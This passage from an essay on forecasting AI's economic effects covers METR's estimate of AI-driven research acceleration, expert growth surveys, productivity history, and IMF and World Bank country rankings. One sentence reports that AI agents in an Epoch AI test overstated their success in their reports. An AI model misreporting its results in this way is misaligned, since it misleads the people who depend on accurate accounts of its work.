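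The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

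The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors.

Even a firm estimate of a doubling would not show whether growth can explode, because calculating λ also requires knowing how much AI had increased research effort. If progress had doubled, λ would be about 1 if research effort had also doubled, but about 0.3 if effort had increased tenfold. The estimate also measures progress on AI benchmarks, and bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy could stop much of that progress from reaching GDP. Still, the estimate is stronger evidence for the research loop than anything in Jones and Tonetti's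 data, which contain no period when machines did much of the work of improving themselves.

Epoch AI tested a harder part of research, inventing a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how AI agents tried to match a training technique that human researchers had recently published and that the agents had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempts by recent leading models achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, and the agents overstated their success in their reports. The test covered one technique, so it cannot show how often AI would fail to invent others.

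The two results are compatible if AI has sped up coding and routine experiments much more than it has sped up invention. Research would then have its own weak links. Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes this argument about programming, though some METR colleagues disagree with the assumptions. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work takes as long as before, even instant coding can at most double their output. Accounts differ on how much of the other work AI already does. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction. The AI Security Institute wrote five months later that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

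## Expert judgement and its record on new technology

Growth models depend on numbers that no data can settle, such as the share of tasks that machines will never learn. A forecaster can avoid choosing those numbers by asking well-informed people how fast they expect the economy to grow. Their answers can allow for slow adoption, politics and other things models leave out. But experts can all be wrong in the same direction. The closest test of their judgement is how well professional forecasters predicted growth as computers and the internet spread.

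### What the experts expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI specialists worked at AI companies, think tanks and research institutes. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour.

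Respondents first judged which of three descriptions would best match AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI assists people and can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotic taxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory.

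A capability counted only if AI matched people on cost and reliability. The scenarios covered what AI could do, not how many firms would use it. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 per cent chance, moderate progress 47 per cent and rapid progress 14 per cent. Superforecasters put the chance of rapid progress at 13 per cent, and the public put it at 18 per cent.

The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly US GDP growth. The last column gives 80 per cent ranges, meaning the forecasters saw a one-in-ten chance of growth below the range and the same chance of growth above it.

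| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

If the American economy grew at the economists' 3.5 per cent, it would be 25 per cent larger in 2050 than under their unconditional forecast. The United States last sustained growth of about 3.5 per cent for ten years between 1992 and 2001. No group's median forecast comes near the 15 to 30 per cent growth of the extreme scenarios, even for a world in which machines outperform people at most work.

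Karger and colleagues also asked respondents to explain their forecasts. Economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, and pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. They expected generative AI to assist with 10 per cent of working hours in 2030, or 24 per cent if progress was rapid, compared with about 3 per cent in 2024. Their forecasts imply that AI will add about half as much to TFP growth by 2030 as information technology did in the late 1990s, and about the same amount as information technology did by 2050.

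About 3 per cent of the invited experts completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, though weighting the answers to correct for this changed little. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel prize winners. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled forecasts towards those rates.

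### Where the experts disagree

Cunningham had concluded from published forecasts that economists disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, rather than about what it would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance (a measure of spread) of the economists' growth forecasts into four parts.

| Source of the spread | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
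| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty. A typical economist thought growth in 2025–29 could be anywhere from 1 to 4 per cent a year, while half the economists put their central estimate between 2 and 3 per cent. About 98 per cent of the disagreement between economists concerned AI's economic effect.

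The economists did disagree about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. This barely affected their growth forecasts because they thought rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. Raising its probability from 6.7 to 20 per cent then adds only about 0.1 points to expected growth (0.133 × 1). If rapid progress raised growth to 18 per cent, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation, the same change would add about two points. The 0.3 per cent in the table therefore depends on the economists' belief that even extremely capable AI would have a modest effect.

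Some of the disagreement about economic effects may come from different assumptions about how capable AI will be. The rapid scenario sets no upper limit on AI's capabilities, so one economist may have imagined AI slightly better than people and another AI far better than people. Their growth forecasts would then differ even if they agreed about economics. Karger and colleagues think this matters little, because the written answers suggest that respondents understood the scenarios in similar ways. They also capped growth at 10 per cent when they calculated the spread of forecasts, which reduces the influence of anyone who expected explosive growth.

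### The record on computers

Since the early 1990s, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has used its Survey of Professional Forecasters to ask forecasters, many of them economists at banks and consultancies, how fast productivity will grow over the next ten years. In *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, Kishor compared the median forecasts with actual growth in output per hour.

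| Date of forecast | Forecast for the next ten years | Growth that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–98 | 1.5% a year | 2.1–2.7% a year |
| 2004 | 2.5% a year | fell to 1.3% a year |
| 2023 | 1.3% a year | not yet known |
| 2026 | 1.8% a year | not yet known |

The forecasters missed the productivity boom that came with computers and the internet, then expected it to continue just as it was ending. Over a decade, growth of 2.1 to 2.7 per cent a year instead of the forecast 1.5 per cent makes output per hour 6 to 12 per cent higher than forecast, while growth of 1.3 per cent instead of the forecast 2.5 per cent makes it 11 per cent lower. These errors of roughly one percentage point a year are larger than the whole effect of AI in most of the task-based estimates, so a forecaster could estimate AI's effect correctly and still get productivity growth badly wrong.

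The forecasters of the 1990s had a good excuse. In February 1997 the official figures put productivity growth over the previous decade at only 0.7 per cent a year, and the first estimate for 1996 was 0.8 per cent. Statisticians later raised the 1996 estimate to 2.7 per cent, after they obtained new data on hours worked and began to count software as investment. A forecast of 1.5 per cent was therefore optimistic given the figures available at the time.

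The Congressional Budget Office, whose projections the United States Congress uses to plan budgets, had the same problem. In 1997 it projected that productivity would grow by 1.15 per cent a year over ten years. By 2001, after the revisions, it had raised this to 2.7 per cent. Over a decade, output per hour would rise by 12 per cent at the first rate and 31 per cent at the second. Much of the difference came from corrections to historical data.

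By 2004 the revised figures clearly showed the boom, so bad data cannot explain that year's error. Kishor finds that throughout the survey's history, forecasters have followed recent growth closely and missed the turning points. IMF forecasters also give past growth too much weight, but their forecasts for poor countries have tended to be too high, whereas the survey's forecasts have missed in both directions.

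A forecaster who ignored recent growth and predicted the long-run average would have done better both times. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since 1947. That is within the range of the growth that followed the 1990s forecasts, and 0.9 points too high for the years after 2004, when the survey was 1.2 points too high. The comparison covers only two episodes and is slightly unfair to the survey, because the 2.2 per cent includes later growth and revisions. But it agrees with the evidence from poor countries that a few years of fast or slow growth are a poor guide to the next ten.

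### The Solow paradox and the J-curve

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American firms had been buying computers for decades, but productivity growth stayed slow until the mid-1990s, a mismatch economists call the Solow paradox.

One explanation is that computers accounted for only about 4 per cent of business income even at the peak of the boom, so improving them added little to the economy as a whole.

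Another explanation is that statisticians did not count everything firms produced. If a bank paid its own programmers to write a system for handling loans, the old accounts treated their wages as a running cost, like electricity. The system added nothing to measured output, although the bank would use it for years. Counting software as investment corrected part of this, but the accounts still largely do not count spending on training staff and reorganising work as investment.

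The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson built this omission into a theory called the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. It moves ten of them to redesign the work around new software and train the others. The remaining 90 workers produce 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although the other ten have created something valuable. After the project, all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity has risen 28 per cent from its low point, but the firm is only 15 per cent more productive than when it started. Official figures understate growth while firms are investing in this way and overstate it later. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting level, roughly in the shape of a J.

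The J-curve theory gives a reason to expect weak productivity figures in the early years of an important technology, but a technology that never pays off would also produce weak figures at first. Someone who cites the J-curve to defend a high AI forecast therefore needs separate evidence, such as heavy spending by firms on retraining and reorganisation. They should also say when the rise is due, because without a date no productivity figure could count against the forecast.

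The computer boom also raised productivity growth for only about a decade. Growth then fell to 1.3 per cent a year, although firms kept buying better computers. This pattern fits a level effect, in which a technology raises productivity without permanently raising its growth rate. Economists who expected computers to matter were right, but predictions of a permanently faster "new economy" were mostly wrong.

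### Forecasts of AI itself

Experts forecasting AI's abilities in recent years have also usually expected slower progress than occurred. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. AI improved much faster than they expected. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), it reached high scores on tests such as MATH that the forecasters had considered very unlikely.

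Forecasters again underestimated progress in Steinhardt's contest for 2023. By then machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters had not. Accounts differ on who did worst at first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* ranks a panel of superforecasters last, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

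In mid-2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The researchers thought it would take years for AI to write a high-school history essay, or to answer easily searchable questions better than an expert, but OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later.

The largest test so far is a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts between June and October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers, on subjects that include AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. They differed on AI. Superforecasters had given the AI advances that did happen an average probability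 of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent, according to the institute's figures as given by Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

These two percentages should be read with care because they cover only events that occurred. A forecaster who gives each of ten events a 10 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated if one of them happens, but the average for the event that happened is still 10 per cent. Unless a large share of the possible advances took place, the low figure does not show that superforecasters underestimated AI. However, the contests and the 2022 survey also suggest underestimation, so counting only events that occurred probably does not explain all of the gap.

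Earlier AI researchers expected progress too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. The recent underestimates are therefore evidence about the period since 2021, when developers increased computing power very quickly, and do not show that experts always underestimate AI progress.

Some answers to the 2025–26 survey may already be too cautious. The economists gave a 39 per cent chance to a slow-progress scenario in which AI can do half of day-long freelance programming jobs in 2030. By late 2026 AI agents were often finishing software tasks of that length, so in programming they were already close to what the scenario describes. The scenario also covers robots and research, and requires AI to be as reliable as a person, so overall progress could still be that slow.

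Underestimating AI progress would have a limited effect on the economists' growth forecasts. Even if they were certain of rapid progress, their forecast for 2025–29 would rise only from 2.5 to 3.3 per cent. In February 2026 members of another expert panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but Karger and colleagues found that the panel's economic forecasts were hardly different. The larger risk is that the economists are wrong about how much very capable AI would raise growth. Nobody can check that judgement against past cases, because no economy has had such AI.

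### The latest productivity figures

American productivity has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s. On 8 December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. That is how much it would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the actual rise over the three months was about 1.2 per cent.

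A month earlier the Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated 3.6 per cent. The revision came almost entirely from new data on output. Growth over the past year was also revised, from the 2.1 per cent in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 per cent. That 0.3-point change is about three times what Acemoglu expects AI to add to labour productivity growth each year. Further revisions may follow, and the experience of 1996 suggests they could be large and take years.

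Quarterly figures also jump around. Productivity grew at an annualised rate of only 2.1 per cent in the second quarter. Over the longer period since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. The recent rate is close to the average since 1947, so productivity growth has only returned to normal. Almost half of the period since 2019 came before ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot explain the whole recovery.

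In the third quarter, output rose while hours worked did not change. In *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a note about earlier figures that showed the same pattern, the fund manager GSFM suspects that AI did little to make workers more productive. When employment barely grows, growth in output raises output per hour. GSFM adds that much of the recent growth came from investment in AI, which requires little labour. If that is right, building data centres has raised measured productivity before the AI inside them has made anyone's work faster. This is the reverse of the J-curve, in which uncounted investment makes productivity look too low at first.

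Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests the reverse, that higher productivity could explain why firms hired so few people. Employment grew by only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter. Output per hour is a ratio, so it cannot show whether firms hired less because their workers produced more, or whether output per hour rose because firms hired less for other reasons. To separate the two, economists would need to compare firms that use AI heavily with similar firms that do not.

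The figures are also compatible with most AI forecasts. Acemoglu's 0.1 points a year would be too small to detect in them. Goldman Sachs predicts a gain of 1.5 points, but only once AI is in wide use, so the 2.4 per cent productivity growth that the bureau reports doesn't refute its forecast. Adding the full 1.5 points to the 1.5 per cent growth of the 2010s would give about 3 per cent a year. Several years of growth above 4 per cent would be hard to reconcile with the lowest forecasts, as would a decade at 2 per cent with the highest.

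Professional forecasters have become slightly more optimistic about productivity. In February 2023, in the first survey after ChatGPT's release, they lowered their ten-year forecast for productivity growth to 1.3 per cent a year. The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) gives a median forecast of 1.8 per cent, up from 1.6 per cent a year earlier. This is still below the rate since 2019, so the typical forecaster expects productivity growth to slow.

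The rise from 1.6 to 1.8 per cent may have nothing to do with AI, since the survey does not record forecasters' reasons. Their ten-year forecast for GDP growth stayed at 2.1 per cent a year, which implies that they now expect hours worked to grow more slowly. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) puts GDP growth between 2.1 and 2.4 per cent a year from 2026 to 2029, slightly below the 2.5 per cent that the economists in Karger's survey expected for 2025–29.

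The Philadelphia Fed asks its ten-year productivity question only in the first quarter, so the 1.8 per cent forecast predates the latest figures. If forecasters behave as they did around 2000, they will raise it after a run of strong growth, whether or not that growth is about to end.

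## Predicting which countries will gain from AI

Most forecasts of AI's economic effect concern the United States. Since 2024, international organisations that advise poorer countries have also estimated which countries stand to gain most. This requires predicting which poor countries will make good use of an opportunity, a task economists did badly in the 1960s.

### How the IMF scores countries

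The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* scores 174 economies from 0 to 1, using data as of 2023. It has four parts:

- **digital infrastructure**, such as internet use, broadband and the cost of going online
- **human capital and labour market policies**, such as schooling, science graduates and retraining
- **innovation and economic integration**, such as research spending, bank credit and tariffs
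- **regulation and ethics**, such as how well laws adapt to digital business

For each indicator, the IMF subtracts the lowest value in the sample and divides by the gap between the highest and the lowest. If internet use ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, a country with 40 per cent of its people online would score 0.25. The IMF then averages the indicators within each of the four parts, and averages those four scores. According to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, Singapore scores 0.80, the United States 0.77, China 0.63, India 0.49 and Bangladesh 0.38.

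The four parts of the IMF's index count equally, but regulation has only two indicators and human capital has eleven. Business people's opinion of how well the law adapts to digital firms therefore makes up an eighth of the total, and the number of science graduates about a fortieth. The IMF warns that many indicators record perceptions, that the index is not meant for ranking countries, and that nobody yet knows which institutions a country needs to use AI throughout its economy. IndiaAI nevertheless reported that India ranked 72nd.

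### From a score to a forecast

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, used the index to forecast TFP gains by region. Their formula is

gain = benchmark gain × (exposure × preparedness) ÷ (benchmark exposure × benchmark preparedness) × access

The benchmark is a country whose gain is assumed. An occupation's exposure rating measures how much the abilities it requires overlap with what AI can do. Occupations rated above the median count as highly exposed, and a sector's exposure is the share of its workers in those occupations.

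| Sector | Low-income countries: share of output | Low-income countries: exposure | United States: share of output | United States: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and most services | 52% | 47% | 68% | 67% |
| Farming, mining, most manufacturing, transport | 37% | 17% | 16% | 43% |
| Finance, telecoms, computers, medicines | 12% | 72% | 16% | 85% |

Output-weighted exposure to AI is 39 per cent in low-income countries and 66 per cent in the United States, a ratio of 0.59. Preparedness is 0.35 in low-income countries and 0.77 in the United States, a ratio of 0.45. If AI raises American TFP by 3 per cent over ten years, scaling that gain by both ratios gives 3 × 0.59 × 0.45, or 0.8 per cent, for low-income countries.

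In most of their scenarios, Cerutti and colleagues set access to chips, data and AI models to 1, which leaves the result unchanged. In one, they cut it to 0.5 for low-income countries and for emerging economies other than China, which would halve the gain to 0.4 per cent.

Weighting by jobs instead of output also lowers the estimated gain, from 0.8 to 0.6 per cent, because farming's share of jobs is much larger than its share of output. This calculation uses the shares of exposed jobs from the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), which are 26 per cent in low-income countries and 60 per cent in advanced economies.

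Cerutti and colleagues then fed their productivity gains into a model of world trade and investment. After ten years, American GDP is 1.9 per cent higher if the assumed gain is low and 5.6 per cent higher if it is high. Low-income countries gain about half as much as advanced economies. If their access is limited, they gain less than a third as much as the United States. Better preparedness narrows the gap but doesn't close it. They call these results scenario-based estimates.

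The benchmark gain is the least certain input, but it does not affect the ranking because changing it scales every country's result equally. The ranking depends on the assumption that a country with half the preparedness score gets half the gain. Cerutti and colleagues cite evidence that institutions and skills affected the spread of earlier technologies, but this does not show that gains are proportional to the score. The scores are also poorly suited to multiplication. In the internet example, one country's score is three times the other's, although the share of its people online is only twice as large.

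### Two invented countries

Coastland has fast internet and weak courts, while Highland has slow internet and a capable government. In both countries, 40 per cent of the economy is exposed to AI, and the benchmark is again an American gain of 3 per cent.

| | Coastland | Highland |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Human capital | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Innovation and integration | 0.50 | 0.40 |
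| Regulation and ethics | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Preparedness, equal weights** | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Forecast gain over ten years | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| **Preparedness, regulation counted twice** | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Forecast gain over ten years | 1.0% | 1.1% |

Coastland ranks first with equal weights, but Highland overtakes it if regulation counts twice. No data yet show which kind of preparedness matters more for AI, so neither weighting is wrong.

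The IMF also combined its indicators using a statistical method that chooses the weights from the data, and got equivalent results. That is reassuring for comparisons such as Denmark with Bangladesh, where one country is ahead on nearly everything. It is less reassuring for countries that have similar totals but different strengths and weaknesses. The serious mistakes of the 1960s involved comparisons like these. Many economists misjudged how South Korea compared with India, though they never doubted that Denmark was better prepared than South Korea.

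### Other estimates and the World Bank's two messages

Other studies also predict that rich countries will gain more. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Bank for International Settlements) finds larger short-run gains in countries with large knowledge-intensive industries and strong digital infrastructure. The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) warns that low-income and lower-middle-income countries may benefit less, because they have few such industries and face barriers to adopting AI.

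The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) extends Acemoglu's task-based method to 52 countries. Expected productivity gains are more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones. Differences in adoption account for about two thirds of the gap and differences in exposure for the rest. In the most optimistic case, AI raises yearly potential growth (the fastest an economy can grow without adding to inflation) from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. The World Bank presents these rates as averages for the 2020s, but AI had added little to growth by 2026, so they make more sense as yearly rates once the gains arrive.

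In June 2026 the World Bank warned that the poorest countries were badly placed to benefit from AI. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* quotes the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, saying AI "could widen rather than narrow the gap" between rich and poor countries. The 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity. *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that leading AI models also have little training data in the languages of roughly half the world's people.

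The data-centre figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a clinic in Malawi can use a model that runs in Ireland. The figure shows that poor countries cannot build leading AI models, but few people expected them to. Language and internet access are more serious obstacles to using AI.

The same June publication suggested that the 2030s could be the best decade for world growth since the 1970s. That scenario assumes that AI raises productivity as much in developing countries as in rich ones, which the World Bank itself calls especially optimistic.

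By August the emphasis had changed. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) suggests that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. In the foreword to the August report, Gill writes that developing economies have "more to gain—and less to fear" than richer ones. The report's estimates support only the claim that they have less to fear. AI could automate 4.5 per cent of jobs in developing countries, against 14.2 per cent in rich ones, but the expected productivity gains in developing countries are less than half those in rich ones.

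### What has changed since the 1960s

Rosenstein-Rodan judged a country's ability to use capital partly from its savings record and partly from general opinion of its administration. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index uses about thirty indicators and a published formula, so anyone with the data can check the result. But many of the indicators are still opinions, collected by survey, and most describe traits that change slowly, so they are a poor guide to when growth will speed up or collapse. Some, such as bank credit and civil liberties, are also much less closely linked to growth than they used to be.

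Economists can now see who is using the technology. By April 2025 about 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. The upper-middle-income figure is too low because the data miss most use in China. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries were online in 2022, so fewer than two people in a thousand there were using ChatGPT.

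The gap is smaller among firms. For its August report, the World Bank surveyed more than 4,200 formal firms with at least five workers in the United States, India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand.

| Share of firms using AI in 2026 | United States | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, firms with 5–19 workers | 24% | 17% |
| Chatbots, firms with 20 or more | 51% | 27% |
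| AI agents or automated processes, all firms | 24% | 10% |

Firms in Kenya and Nigeria reported AI adoption rates similar to American ones, while firms in Mexico and Thailand, which are much richer than Kenya and Nigeria, reported lower rates. Ranking the six countries by income would therefore have put their adoption rates in the wrong order. In Nigeria, 21 per cent of firms that keep their records mainly by hand were using AI, mostly through chatbots on mobile phones. Cheap access to AI through phones thus lets some firms skip steps that the index counts as preparation.

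However, the survey leaves out most of the economy. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 per cent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves.

### Scarce experts or lost exports

Optimists argue that AI supplies what poor countries lack most, which is expert knowledge. Training enough doctors, teachers and farm advisers takes decades, but a nurse or farmer with a phone can consult an AI system now. Optimists think exposure measures understate how much poor countries will gain, because those measures count only tasks that people already do and so miss diagnosis in a village with no doctor.

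Pessimists argue that AI will take over the jobs that workers in poor countries do for customers in rich ones. About 1.3 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced services. If AI can answer the calls, an American bank no longer needs workers in Manila. Robots that can do complex work could also make low wages less of an advantage in manufacturing, though there is little evidence of this so far.

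The pessimists' argument reveals a flaw in the forecasting formula, in which more exposure to AI always raises a country's expected gain. A call-centre worker in Manila counts as exposed and so raises the forecast for the Philippines, even if the worker loses the job and the foreign client keeps the savings.

So far the evidence is mixed. The World Bank cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer-support agents in the Philippines 15 per cent more productive. At that rate a firm needs 13 per cent fewer agents to handle the same number of calls, so employment falls unless cheaper service brings in more work. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025. In South Asia, the arrival of generative AI cut monthly job listings by about 20 per cent in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. But in another analysis,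 the fall across all South Asian firms was only 1.6 per cent, and in a comparison of 84 economies, the effect on job postings outside rich countries was too small to distinguish from zero. Some other studies find that AI increases outsourcing by making workers abroad more productive.

A few outsourced jobs can contribute a lot to growth. In Kenya, knowledge-intensive services such as finance and computing provided 2 per cent of jobs but 19 per cent of growth between 2006 and 2019. AI also creates exports that the preparedness index does not include. Low- and middle-income countries supply at least a third of world exports of the chips, electronics and other goods that AI needs. China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand are the largest exporters among them.

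The August report shows how hard it is to turn these arguments into forecasts for single countries. It lists Egypt among the countries where AI is more likely to raise employment as exports expand. It also lists Egypt among those where job losses could be substantial, because the country has tried to become a regional centre for service exports. Both could happen, so the two claims together do not predict whether Egypt will gain.

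### Evidence from the field

The strongest evidence for the optimists comes from trials of narrow tools. A randomised trial in Ghana tested Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils text on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year's worth of extra learning, at a cost of about $5 each. Another randomised trial, in 40 Kenyan health facilities, tested a Swahili chatbot for new and expectant mothers. Those given access learned more and sought care more often. More than 3 million users have since signed up.

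Other results measure activity more than benefit. In Bangladesh, AI analysis of eye images raised the number of patients screened each day for diabetic eye disease by nearly 40 per cent, but the figure doesn't show how many kept their sight. In the Indian state of Telangana, farmers who received AI weather forecasts changed what they spent on their crops, and some saved as much as $560. The average saving would be more useful to a forecaster.

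There have also been failures. A medical AI system in Nigeria recommended too many laboratory tests because its training data came from rich countries. In Bangladesh, a system that used mobile-phone data to choose poor households for cash payments was less accurate than traditional methods. In Kenya, an AI business adviser on WhatsApp helped owners whose businesses were already doing well but hurt the performance of the rest, who more often followed generic advice that did not suit them. The Kenyan result matters most for the optimists' case because it suggests that people need some expertise to benefit from the expertise AI offers.

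These studies cannot yet support a national forecast. According to the World Bank, only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. In education, a child who learns more mathematics in 2026 will not add to GDP until well into the 2030s.

### What would show a ranking was wrong

GDP figures for 2030 will not be enough to test predictions about which countries gain from AI. In the worked example, AI adds about 0.08 percentage points a year to growth in low-income countries and 0.3 in the United States. The typical error for a single country in Pritchett and Summers was 1.6 points a year. If errors were independent across countries, averaging over 50 countries would reduce this to about 0.2 points, which is still roughly the size of the difference between the two AI effects. The averaged error would in fact be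 larger, because a world recession or an oil shock affects many countries at once. A useful test has to measure the steps through which AI affects GDP.

| Prediction | Evidence against it by about 2030 |
|---|---|
| Better-prepared countries gain more | Among countries with similar incomes in 2023, those with higher scores have not adopted AI faster or more deeply |
| The gap in adoption between rich and poor countries widens | The share of people using AI has risen by more percentage points in poor countries than in rich ones |
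| Exposure to AI is an advantage | Countries with many exposed export jobs have lost service exports, while similar countries with fewer such jobs have not |
| AI makes up for scarce experts | Large randomised trials find little effect on pupils' learning, patients' health or farmers' incomes |
| AI removes export jobs | Call-centre and software employment has kept growing in the Philippines and India |

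Comparisons between countries with similar incomes matter most, because a ranking that only separates rich countries from poor ones adds nothing to a list of incomes. Rwanda is a good case to watch because, according to a World Bank blog post, it was the only low-income "overperformer" in a study that compared countries' scores on the IMF's index with what their economies would predict. If Rwandan firms and clinics use AI no more in 2030 than those in equally poor countries, Rwanda's high score will have measured good laws and plans that made little difference to adoption.

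## Does the record carry over to AI forecasts?

Governments are setting budgets and pensions now, so they can't wait until the 2030s to learn which AI forecasts were right. They can look at how earlier growth forecasts turned out. The argument that this record should lower confidence in AI forecasts has four steps:

1. Growth forecasts for poor countries failed.
2. They failed for general reasons, and not just because some countries had bad luck.
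3. AI forecasts share those reasons.
4. Forecasters should therefore give wider ranges for AI's effect.

The steps come from different authors. Easterly's tests of the financing gap and Acemoglu and Robinson's post about Rosenstein-Rodan support the claim that the forecasts failed. Pritchett and Summers supply many of the general reasons. They also advised anyone making global projections to allow very wide ranges for countries growing unusually fast or slowly, but they were writing about China and India, not AI.

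The evidence that AI forecasts share the faults of past growth forecasts is less direct. Kishor sees close parallels with the 1990s, when forecasters missed the effect of computers. Kose and colleagues say that credibly estimating how new technologies affect growth is "difficult, if not impossible". The World Economic Forum's *Why economists and scientists disagree on long-term growth* (2018) adds that neither profession has a great record of long-term prediction.

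### Did the old forecasts fail for general reasons?

Jim O'Neill, the economist who coined the term BRICs for Brazil, Russia, India and China, disputes that the forecasts failed. He argues that projections of national growth "have largely been borne out" and that a forecaster needs to know only how fast a country's workforce and productivity will grow (O'Neill, 2019).

The size of the workforce is the easier part of a growth forecast. *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) compared the scenarios that climate researchers use with what happened between 2005 and 2017. The population projections were quite accurate, but most projections of growth in GDP per head were too high. In the newer of two sets of scenarios, they were too high in every region of the world. One reason may be the assumption that poor countries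 will catch up with rich ones. *Common climate impact assessments underestimate future vulnerability*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), points out that the poorest countries catch up strongly with the richest in 14 of the 15 growth projections behind the newer set. From 1970 to 2014, they had grown hardly any faster than the richest. O'Neill's defence therefore works best for the workforce, which is the part of a growth forecast that AI would affect least.

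The failed forecasts have five recurring causes. Forecasters relied on a single source of growth, usually investment, extrapolated recent growth, used coefficients that later changed, left out politics, and sometimes had reasons to please governments or lenders.

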